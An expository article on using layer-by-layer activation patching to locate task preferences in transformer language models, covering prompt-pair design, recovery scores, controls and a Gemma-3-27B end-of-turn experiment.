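# Finding where a transformer stores its preferences: activation patching by layer and what it says about a hierarchy of features

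## Layers, activations and preferences: the background

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs a language model on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures whether the output changes. The method comes from interpretability research, the study of the computations inside trained models. Early studies used it to examine gender bias, logical inference and factual recall, and researchers have since applied it to preferences. A preference here is a model's stable tendency to choose one option over another, which researchers measure from its choices. For example, a model offered a choice between writing a poem and solving an equation may choose the poem nearly every time, whichever task comes first. Patching the network one layer at a time might show where that tendency is stored.

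### How a prompt passes through the network

Most current language models are decoder transformers. Such a model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token's place in the text is its token position. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. It keeps a separate vector for each position at every layer. These vectors and the other intermediate values of a run are the model's activations.

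A chat model might receive the prompt "Task A: write a short poem about rain. Task B: solve 3x + 5 = 20. Which do you choose, Task A or Task B?" After this text, an end-of-turn token closes the user's message, and one or two more special tokens open the assistant's reply. The model produces its answer, here a single letter, at the position of the last special token.

Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the vector that is already there. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, then

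$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the feed-forward block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this rule, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity: the vector after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to it, something that layer 3 wrote can still be there at layer 30, unless a later block cancels it. And a researcher who replaces the whole vector at layer 30 replaces thirty layers of additions at once. The result concerns all that has accumulated by then, and says little about what layer 30 itself did.

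Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes what one head does at one position: it takes in the residual streams at that position and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream at the current position. For position $t$,

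$$\text{head output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, W h_i,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ sum to one and the matrix $W$, which the model learned in training, picks out what to copy. At the token "rain", say, a head might bring in the fact that the word "poem" came shortly before.

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back, with the same weights at every position. According to Barez and colleagues, these blocks often transform features and retrieve facts. A feature is a property that the activations represent, often as a direction in the space of possible vectors. Since feed-forward blocks and rescaling never look beyond their own position, attention is the only operation that carries anything from one token to another, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. (Some hybrid models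 have other layers that do so too.)

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position. It rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Another function turns the scores into probabilities. For the prompt above, the relevant quantity is the difference between the logits of "A" and "B".

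The sum in the attention formula runs only over positions up to $t$, so the states at the tokens of Task A cannot depend on the tokens of Task B, which come later. Replacing Task B's equation with a request for malware would leave the states over "a short poem about rain" unchanged. Those states may describe the poem task, and they may even contain some measure of how attractive it is, but they cannot contain a comparison with an alternative that the model has yet to process. A comparison is possible only from the tokens of Task B onward, including the question and the special tokens after it.

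Under the same rule, information about a text can reach the answer only through the positions after it, as Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread*. These include the last position, which can also attend to the text directly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that shows this movement. The models completed "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the researchers patched states from this version into one with "actor" in place of "linguist". The patch worked at the subject's own token in early layers and at the final token in late layers. An early-layer patch at the final token can therefore fail even though the information is intact a few words earlier.

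### Description, valuation and choice

A study of preferences might locate any of three things. A description records what an option is, such as a short, harmless poem about weather. A valuation records how favourable the option is to the model in its present context. The choice is the outcome of comparing the options. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, illustrate the difference between description and valuation with ice cream, which one may represent as cold or as good.

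They also have evidence that one can change without the other inside a model. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, and gave each task a utility, a number fitted so that differences between utilities predict the choices. They then trained a probe, a simple and usually linear model that reads a property from activations, to predict these utilities. To test what the probe was reading, they took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a benign request on the same topic, and supplied replies that complied. When the model was in its default role of assistant, the probe scored the benign version higher by 4.52 points on average. When a prompt gave the model an "evil" persona, the probe scored the harmful version higher by 1.15. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text, scored the benign version higher under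 both prompts. The tasks had not changed, so the first probe's scores should not have reversed if it were reading only a description of them.

A choice requires at least two options, whereas a valuation requires only one. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on prompts that each contained a single task.

After a model chooses the poem, it must still produce the letter that stands for it. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated this step in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model they tested could give the colour as a word with perfect accuracy, but some did poorly when the answer had to be a letter.

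All of this makes a patching result harder to interpret. Suppose a copied state changes the answer from "A" to "B". The state may have carried a different description, from which the later layers computed a new valuation and a new choice. It may instead have carried the valuation, the finished choice, or only the letter. The output is the same in each case. The position of the patch rules out some of these explanations, since a state at Task A's tokens cannot contain the choice. Varying what the two prompts have in common also helps to separate them.

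### Activation patching in five steps

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure, which reduces to five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the one respect under study and that draw different answers from the model.
2. Run the model on one of them, the donor run, and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the other, the recipient run, and record its ordinary answer.
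4. Run the recipient prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and one position, with the saved value from the donor run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.
5. Compare the new answer with the two ordinary ones, and repeat for the next layer, position or component.

Other papers call the donor "source" or "clean" and the recipient "destination", "base" or "corrupted". Many report the result as a recovery score, which measures what share of the gap between the two unpatched answers the patch closes.

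In the running example, the recipient prompt can list the poem as Task A and the equation as Task B, and the donor prompt can reverse the order. A model that prefers the poem answers "A" to the recipient prompt and "B" to the donor prompt. The researcher copies the donor's vector at the end-of-turn token into the recipient run at one layer, such as layer 30, and checks whether the answer changes to "B". Gilg and colleagues did this in Gemma-3-27B and found that the answer usually flipped, but only when they patched within a narrow band of layers.

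The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the recipient prompt. Patching finds the states that deal with the landmark when the donor is "The Louvre is in", and those that deal with the language when the donor is an Italian translation of the recipient. It cannot detect anything the two prompts share. In the task example, both prompts ask for a choice between the same two tasks, so patching cannot reveal what makes the model treat the question as a choice.

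The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find which neurons produced the difference, they left "nurse" in the text and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had with "man". In the same year, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) defined the interchange intervention, which replaces a vector with the one that a different input produced at the same location. They used it to test whether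 BERT, an earlier transformer, followed a particular algorithm for reasoning about negation, and found that it did on several subsets of their examples, the largest with 98. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the layer-by-position map in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They fed GPT-2 XL a thousand factual statements, added noise to the subject of each (the "Space Needle", for instance), and restored one internal state at a time to its value without the noise. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. Later work has mostly replaced the noise with a second natural prompt, a practice that Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

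### Three meanings of "stored"

Papers often say that a model "stores" a fact or a preference at some layer. This can mean that the information is readable there, that the model uses it, or that it is sufficient to change the output. Different experiments test these three claims. Probes test whether information is readable. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the activations to test whether behaviour depends on it. Patching and steering both test sufficiency. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run to see whether behaviour shifts.

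A good probe score is weak evidence that a model uses the information the probe reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had just given a wrong one. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, yet removing the directions those probes relied on had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more graded result. The researchers broke a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B down into features and removed them in groups of equal size. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing those that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

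Some philosophers would not use the word "represent" in such cases. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform the task at hand. Patching meets only part of this demanding standard. A successful patch shows that the activation was "causally sufficient to produce that behavior in the target context" (*PatchLens*, 2026), but not that the model needs that activation. For example, Gilg and colleagues could shift Gemma's choices almost completely by adding their preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. But when they removed the same direction from every token at a given layer, 98 to 99% of the choices stayed the same.

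"Stored" can also mean stored in the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. Meng and colleagues looked for facts stored in this sense, and edited weights to test their account. Activation patching alone locates where information "becomes causally effective during inference", as *Weight Patching* (2026) puts it. That place may be well downstream of the weights that produced the information.

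### What a layer-by-layer result leaves open

If both prompts end in the same token, a patching sweep at the last position goes from no effect to full effect in any transformer, whatever the model computes in between. Copying the donor's starting vector there changes nothing because the two prompts' vectors are identical, and copying the donor's state after the final layer reproduces its answer exactly because the output depends on nothing else. So if a patch at layer 30 restores the donor's preference and a patch at layer 10 does not, this alone does not show a feature hierarchy, in which early layers hold simple features, such as words, topics and tone, and later layers build the preference out of them. Such a hierarchy may exist, and the patch at layer 10 might have failed because the model had not yet formed a preference. But it could just as well have failed because the preference, or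 everything needed to work it out, was at another position that the patch left alone.

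## Choosing the preference, the prompt pair and the score

Before patching anything, a researcher has to choose which preference to look for, which two prompts to compare and how to score a change in the answer. These choices limit what the researcher can learn from patching each layer.

### Measuring the preference

A single answer is poor evidence of a preference. A model that answers "A" when the poem comes first may favour poems, or it may lean towards whatever comes first. Asking in both orders separates the two. Suppose the margin, the log-odds of "A" over "B", is the sum of a preference $d$ for the poem and a lean $b$ towards the letter A. Then

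$$m_{\text{poem first}} = b + d, \qquad m_{\text{poem second}} = b - d.$$

The preference is half the difference between the margins, and the lean is half their sum. With margins of +2.5 and −0.5, the preference is 1.5 and the lean is 1.0. Real biases may not add up so neatly, but the arithmetic shows when a pair is useless for patching. If the lean exceeds the preference, the model gives the same letter in both orders, so there is no answer for a patch to flip.

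Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this format to test whether language models have consistent values. They took 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could reply only "A" or "B", and the researchers pooled the answers from both orders. Gilg and colleagues adapted the procedure to tasks. In an earlier report on their project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the model is told to choose one of two tasks and complete it, beginning with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The model therefore has to do the task it chooses, while *Utility Engineering* only asked for an answer.

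Gilg and colleagues drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real user queries, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. Such a varied pool produces strong preferences, which are easier to trace than weak ones. In the earlier report, Gemma-3-27B strongly favoured mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. To fit utilities, the researchers showed each pair in one random order, so that the effects of position would cancel out on average. For the patching experiment, they instead ran all 4,950 pairs from a set of 100 tasks in both orders, five times each.

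Thousands of separate choices are hard to work with, so both groups summarised them by fitting a utility to each option. They used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which an option's appeal varies from one occasion to the next. The appeal of option $o$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$, and the language model picks whichever option has the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

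$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. Fixing the combined variance at one gives the simpler form in the earlier report:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

Gilg and colleagues then searched for the utilities under which the observed choices were most probable.

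Suppose a model picks the poem over the equation 84% of the time, and the equation over a tax form 84% of the time. Since $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, the utilities in each pair differ by one unit. The poem's utility is then two units higher than the tax form's, so the model should pick the poem about 98% of the time, even if that pair was never tested. If the model preferred the tax form to the poem, its preferences would form a cycle, which no set of utilities could reproduce. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and found that the probability of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

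Adding 5 to every utility changes no predicted choice, so only the differences between utilities are meaningful. A utility of zero does not mean indifference, and utilities from two separate fits need rescaling before they can be compared.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) was able to cover all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, asking about each pair ten times, but six thousand tasks form about 18 million pairs. For large sets, Mazeika and colleagues use an adaptive algorithm that favours pairs whose current estimates are close and which have had few comparisons. In the earlier report on Gemma, about 15 comparisons per task were enough for stable results. Three new runs with different random seeds produced utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

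The utilities also changed little when the task pool or the prompt changed. Gilg and colleagues refitted them five times, leaving out one collection of tasks each time, and the new utilities correlated with the old at between 0.931 and 0.990. Adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" gave a correlation of 0.975 on a sample of 200 tasks. Changing the persona had a much larger effect. Utilities under the "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with the default ones, so these preferences are stable only for a given persona.

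Refusals are a weakness of the method. When the earlier report's researchers repeated the procedure with GPT-OSS-120B, the model refused about 35% of harmful requests, which they suspected had distorted the utilities for those tasks. Refusals are also a problem in patching, because when a model declines both tasks, the margin doesn't reflect a choice between them.

### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

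A utility that predicts a model's choices well may still not affect anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting policies. They presented each pair in both orders, counted an unusable reply as half a vote for each option, and held out 5% of the pairs. The utilities predicted choices in the held-out pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and domain was 0.889.

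In the next experiment, the outcomes served as rewards. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and the prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the two texts without seeing the sponsor's promise. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), and no combination of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

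The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort, quality rose reliably in 25 of 28 combinations, and the entries with the appeal won 76.8% of the decided comparisons. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays changed the result. More than half of the main comparisons ended in ties, so the 51.2% describes only the rest, and the experiment left out the most capable models of the time because of their cost. Still, the result is strong evidence that these utilities do not act as incentives for writing.

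Some evidence suggests that preferences carry over to other choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models diagnose patients and worked out from the decisions how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. These inferred weights described the models' later decisions much better than the models' own statements did. In both studies, though, the models were again choosing between options.

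This limits what we can conclude from a patching experiment. If copying a state at layer 30 turns "A" into "B", that state can cause a choice between two options in the prompt. It may have no influence on how well the model writes the poem, or on what the model does when it isn't offered an alternative. Calling the state a motive would require a further experiment, such as patching it while the model writes and having blind judges compare the texts, as Zhou and Ackerman did.

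### Building the prompt pair

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, states that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". For preferences, there are four common ways to alter the prompt.

| Change between the prompts | What stays the same | What a successful patch may contain |
|---|---|---|
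| Swap the order of the options | Both tasks and the preferred task | The slot or letter to choose, or a valuation attached to each slot |
| Change one word in a task | The other task, the order and the remaining words | The word, its tone or harmfulness, a new valuation, the choice or the letter |
| Change the persona | Both tasks and their order | The persona, its tone or readiness to refuse, new valuations, the choice or the letter |
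| Add noise to a task's tokens | All the other tokens | Anything about the task that the noise destroyed |

Swapping the order changes the least, since both prompts contain the same words. A model with a stable preference favours the poem in both runs, so a state that contained only "the poem is better" would not change the answer. To flip the answer, the state must contain something tied to position, such as "choose the second task" or "answer B". Gilg and colleagues therefore tried other recipient prompts. In one, they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, so that information about the donor's tasks would no longer apply. In another, they kept the tasks but labelled them 1 and 2, so that an instruction to produce the letter B would not work.

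An order swap also works better for patching at some positions than at others. The two prompts have about the same length, so their end-of-turn tokens line up, but the words in the swapped text do not. The twelfth token, for example, may be "poem" in one run and "solve" in the other. Software may not detect the mismatch. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score replies, cuts the donor's states to the recipient's length and copies them position by position, which pairs unrelated words wherever the texts diverge.

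Changing one word keeps nearly everything in the two prompts aligned, provided the new word has as many tokens as the old. But the choice of word affects what patching traces. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, starts from "The number of a's in apple is" and changes either the word to "ada" or the letter to "p". Both changes move the correct answer from one to two. Patching traces the word's spelling with the first pair and the letter being counted with the second.

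Zhang and Nanda saw the same effect in a standard test, where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three of the model's attention heads are known to copy the name into the output. Patching missed most of these heads when the researchers changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

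For a preference, the altered word might turn "write a friendly letter" into "write a threatening letter", which would make most models choose the equation instead. A patch that reverses this effect could have restored any step between the word and the answer. In the first layers, a patch at the altered word will succeed just by putting the old word back.

Changing the persona changes the preference while keeping both tasks and their order the same. This comes closest to isolating a valuation, but a persona can also change other behavior. The "evil" prompt that Gilg and colleagues used, a paragraph about a man called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty, may change the model's tone and willingness to refuse as well as its task preferences. Gemma has no separate place for such instructions, so the paragraph goes into the user's message before the tasks, where it can affect the state at every later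 token. To test their probe, the same researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only one sentence, so that the character was either "fascinated by" a subject or found it "painfully dull". Such pairs could also be used for patching, and they would leave far fewer alternative explanations for the results than the "evil" prompt.

Zhang and Nanda based their 2023 advice against adding noise on a direct comparison with replacing the key words with similar ones. They tested both methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as in earlier work, while word replacement produced almost no peak. Across their settings, noise made the peak two to five times as high.

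Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the network into states it never enters on real text, and they found some evidence for this in the John and Mary sentences. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the name gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct one. After a word replacement, the pattern was the same with the names' roles swapped, but after noise the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide these name-copying heads recovered the whole effect after a word replacement, with a score of 1.04, but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda did not dismiss all results from noise. For some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peak.

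A similar objection applies to two other substitutes for a donor run. Some researchers have overwritten activations with zeros, and others with an average over many prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records the argument that both take the model too far from any activations it could really have.

### Scoring a patch

Let $m$ be the log-odds of the donor's answer over the recipient's answer, so that a positive margin favours the donor's. For a single-letter answer this is just the difference between the two logits. The recovery score is then

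$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A patch that doesn't change the margin scores 0, and one that reproduces the donor's margin scores 1. The score is above 1 if the patch overshoots the donor's margin and below 0 if it moves the margin in the wrong direction.

In an invented example, the recipient prompt lists the poem first and the model answers "A", while the donor prompt lists it second and the model answers "B". The donor's margin is +2.0 and the recipient's is −1.5. By the arithmetic for order effects, the model has a preference of 1.75 for the poem and a lean of 0.25 towards the letter B. The table gives the results of two patches. If the two letters are the only possible answers, a margin of $m$ gives "B" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

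| Run | Margin | Probability of "B" | $R$ | Recovery in probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unpatched | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Weaker patch | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.38 | A |
| Stronger patch | +0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | B |
| Donor, unpatched | +2.0 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | B |

The stronger patch flips the choice, with $R = (0.6 + 1.5)/(2.0 + 1.5) = 0.60$. The weaker patch covers more than a third of the distance without flipping the choice, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would count it as a complete failure.

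The answer flips when the patched margin passes zero, which requires

$$R > \frac{-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

Here the threshold is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. If the recipient's margin were −0.2 and the donor's +3.0, a score of 0.07 would be enough. If the margins were −3.0 and +0.2, the score would have to be about 0.94. A high flip rate can therefore come from weak preferences as well as strong patches, so it is hard to interpret without the unpatched margins.

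In the table, the logit and probability scales nearly agree because the preferences are mild, but they diverge when preferences are strong. Suppose the margins are +6 and −6, and a patch moves the recipient to −3. Then $R$ is 0.25, but the probability of "B" has risen only from 0.002 to 0.047, which is less than 5% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the logit scale is the better guide because most effects of patching add up on it, whereas probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses the others. In a layer sweep, a preference that built up evenly over ten layers could therefore look on the probability scale as if it had appeared in two.

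Zhang and Nanda found another problem with using probability as the score. Some components work against the correct answer, and patching should give them a negative score. But in their test the altered prompt had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using probability, they missed one of two such heads in GPT-2 small, but they found both using the logit difference. They recommended the logit difference, though they tested no model with more than six billion parameters.

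Researchers in 2026 still use the logit difference or a close variant, but they tend to report other measures with it, because a rise in the difference doesn't show whether the donor's answer became more likely or the recipient's answer became less likely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched Qwen3-4B on 160 prompt pairs in all 36 layers. It reported the logit difference and the log-probability of each answer, and counted an effect as significant only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

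Another token, such as the first word of a refusal, may also be more probable than either answer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia et al., 2026) accepts a measurement only if the permitted answers together receive at least half of the next-token probability.

Longer answers need a different margin. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of every token in each answer, takes the difference between the two totals, and then applies the same formula for $R$. With answers such as "Task A:" and "Task B:", the word "Task" contributes equally to both totals and cancels out. If the model answers on a scale, there is no single alternative to compare with. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which uses ten levels of confidence, therefore subtracts the average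 logit of the other nine levels from the logit of the original level. It also reports the share of trials in which the first token changed.

Averaging the scores of many pairs can be very misleading when some pairs are close to a tie. Suppose a patch shifts the margin by 0.2 in each of two pairs, one with a gap of 3.5 between donor and recipient and the other with a gap of 0.1. The scores are 0.06 and 2.0, and their average of 1.03 looks like complete recovery. Dividing the total shift by the total gap gives 0.11. The chart-reading researchers confirmed that no gap in their data was smaller than one millionth, but that only guards against division by zero. It is safer to average the margins before dividing, or to use the fitted utilities to select pairs with a clear preference.

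### Restoring a preference and disrupting it

A patch can go in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two directions test different things. Restoring copies a state from a run that shows the preference into a run that lacks it, to test whether the state is sufficient to bring the preference back. Disrupting copies a state in the opposite direction, to test whether the preference depends on that state.

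Suppose two components are both active in the run with the preference and both inactive in the other run. In an AND case, the model shows the preference only if both are active, while in an OR case it does so if at least one is active.

| | Restore one component | Disrupt one component |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the preference needs both | No effect | Preference disappears |
| OR: either is enough | Preference appears | No effect |

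A researcher who only restores will miss both components in the AND case, and one who only disrupts will miss both in the OR case. Either could conclude that the components do nothing. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring and left the comparison with disrupting for future work. In *reward-lens*, the user can patch in either direction between a preferred and a less preferred reply to the same request. When disrupting, a score of 1 means that the patch has removed the preference entirely, so a reader has to check which direction a score refers to.

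With an order swap, both prompts have the preference, so every patch both restores the donor's answer and disrupts the recipient's. If the answer "B" requires two components to favour B, then "A" requires only one of them to favour A. Patching one component will then fail when the donor's answer is "B" and succeed when it is "A". Running each pair in both directions reveals this difference, unless the two results are averaged.

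### Controls

Even a well-scored patch can change an answer for uninteresting reasons. Several checks help to rule these out:

- Patch a run into itself. Overwriting a state with its own saved copy should leave the margin unchanged, and any difference points to a fault in the code, such as copying from the wrong layer.
- Add a random vector of equal size. A large enough push in any direction might upset the model's answer, so the donor's state has to do more than a random change of the same length.
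- Use an unrelated donor. A random vector resembles nothing that the model normally computes, which makes it an easy control to beat. A state from the same position in a prompt about other tasks is a harder one. If it works just as well, the patch did not depend on the particular tasks.
- Patch in both directions, for the reasons above.
- Choose the layer and position on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. If a researcher tests a hundred places that have no effect, about five will pass a test at the 5% level by chance, and the best of them will look impressive.

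It also helps to confirm that a patch can work at all. In most transformers, replacing the states at every position after one layer must reproduce the donor's answer, because later layers have no other input. Gemma-4-E4B is an exception, according to You et al. Its last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention information from earlier layers, so from layer 23 onward nothing reads the states before the final position, and a failed patch to those states is not evidence about preferences.

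The study by You and colleagues is a good example of choosing sites on separate data. Seven open-weight models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or pay to consult an expert. At the highest price, a model earned less from the expert's correct answer than from its own wrong answer, yet the models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. To find internal states behind these decisions, You and colleagues patched three models. The two prompts in a pair contained the same question but differed in the price or in how they described it. For instance, the price was 0 in one prompt and 0.1 points in the other.

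They first scanned eight layers at three positions, using 128 questions from the MMLU-Redux benchmark. At the last position they excluded roughly the final tenth of the layers, where a patch succeeds almost by construction. They then fixed one layer for the token that stated the cost and one for the last token of the prompt, and tested both on 512 questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Part of the test used new wording and prices. They patched in both directions, replaced states with themselves as a check, and subtracted the effect of random changes of equal size.

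The test covered three models, two positions, three kinds of change and two sets of wording and prices, for a total of 36 comparisons. A comparison passed if the effects in both directions were significant after correction for 72 tests and had the signs expected from the first scan. Although the sites had ranked highest in that scan, only 18 of the 36 comparisons passed.

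## Patching layer by layer and reading the curve

Each patch gives a score for one layer and one token position. In a layer sweep, the researcher keeps the position fixed, repeats the patch at each layer and plots the scores as a curve. The curve's shape depends partly on what the model computes and partly on the choice of position, whose effect would look the same in any ordinary transformer.

### Running a sweep

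For each pair of prompts, the donor prompt runs only once, because the researcher can save its state at the chosen position after every layer. The recipient prompt runs once per layer, with only that layer's state overwritten at that position. The researcher then averages the results over many pairs and plots them against the layer number. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, counts a flip only if "A" and "B" together keep at least 30% of the probability. This excludes patches that merely damage the output, and is a looser form of the rule that You and colleagues used.

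Repeating the sweep at every position produces a map, with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. This takes a lot of computing, since a prompt of 34 tokens in a model of 36 layers needs 34 × 36 = 1,224 patched runs for each pair, in each direction. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* includes a map of this size for Qwen3-4B, which had to choose between short-term and long-term options. From layer 20 onward, patching had most of its effect at the last token. The researchers' summary of the map is that the model reads the goal, then the question, and chooses at the end.

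A sweep at a single position can miss most of an effect. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), the researchers trained short sequences of vectors that changed a model's answers to syllogisms when placed before the prompt. They then copied states from a run without this prefix into a run with it, and measured how much of the prefix's effect disappeared. At layer 35 of 40 in a Qwen3.6 model, copying the states at all the prompt's tokens removed 80% of the effect. Copying only the state at the answer token removed 5%, and copying those at the syllogism's own tokens removed none. A sweep of the answer token alone would therefore have found almost nothing at that layer, even though most of the effect was already present elsewhere in the prompt.

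Neighbouring tokens can differ just as much. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests where a model plans a rhyme. In one pair of prompts, a line of verse ends in "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear", followed by a comma and a line break. The researchers copied one state from the donor and checked how often the next line rhymed with the donor's word. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the donor's rhyme 63% of the time, while patching the comma just before it did almost nothing at any layer. Patching the line break had no effect in the smaller Gemma 3 models or in Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. A result from one token may therefore not hold for the next token or for another model.

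### The end-of-turn experiment in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues patched the end-of-turn token layer by layer. They used pairs from their 100 tasks, with the two orders of each pair as donor and recipient. In Gemma's chat format, this token is followed by a line break, the tokens that introduce the assistant, and another line break. The model answers after all of these, so the end-of-turn state can affect the answer only if attention carries information forward from it. The researchers patched the first line break together with the end-of-turn token. In a pilot, patching that line break alone had no effect.

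The share of choices that flipped depended strongly on the layer:

| Layer patched | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | Near zero |
| 25 to 27 | Rising |
| 28 to 34 | Above half |
| 35 and later | Near zero |

The researchers plot results for layers 25 to 39 of the model's 62, using 932 orderings at each layer, where an ordering is one pair of tasks in one order. They report the near-zero rate up to layer 24 only in the text, so the evidence for those layers is less detailed.

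They also replaced the end-of-turn state at every layer at once, so that later tokens never had access to the recipient's own version. This flipped 56.9% of 9,611 orderings, excluding a few with unreadable answers or no clear choice before the patch. Patches at single layers from 28 to 34 also flipped more than half, so patching one well-chosen layer seems to have about as much effect as patching all of them. The comparison is only rough because the two samples differ in size.

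More than 40% of choices did not flip even then. The tokens after end-of-turn can also attend to the two tasks directly, which may let the model recover its original choice. Another possible reason is that the 100 tasks cover the whole range of utilities, so some pairs must be close to a tie. In those pairs, a lean towards one letter can decide the answer and leave the patch nothing to flip. Flip rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

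### What the copied state contained

To find out what the state contained, Gilg and colleagues patched all layers again on 200 orderings, using their altered recipient prompts. With the original tasks and labels, the patch flipped about 84% of choices. With the labels changed to Task 1 and Task 2, it still flipped about 75%, so most of the effect must come from something more general than the letter.

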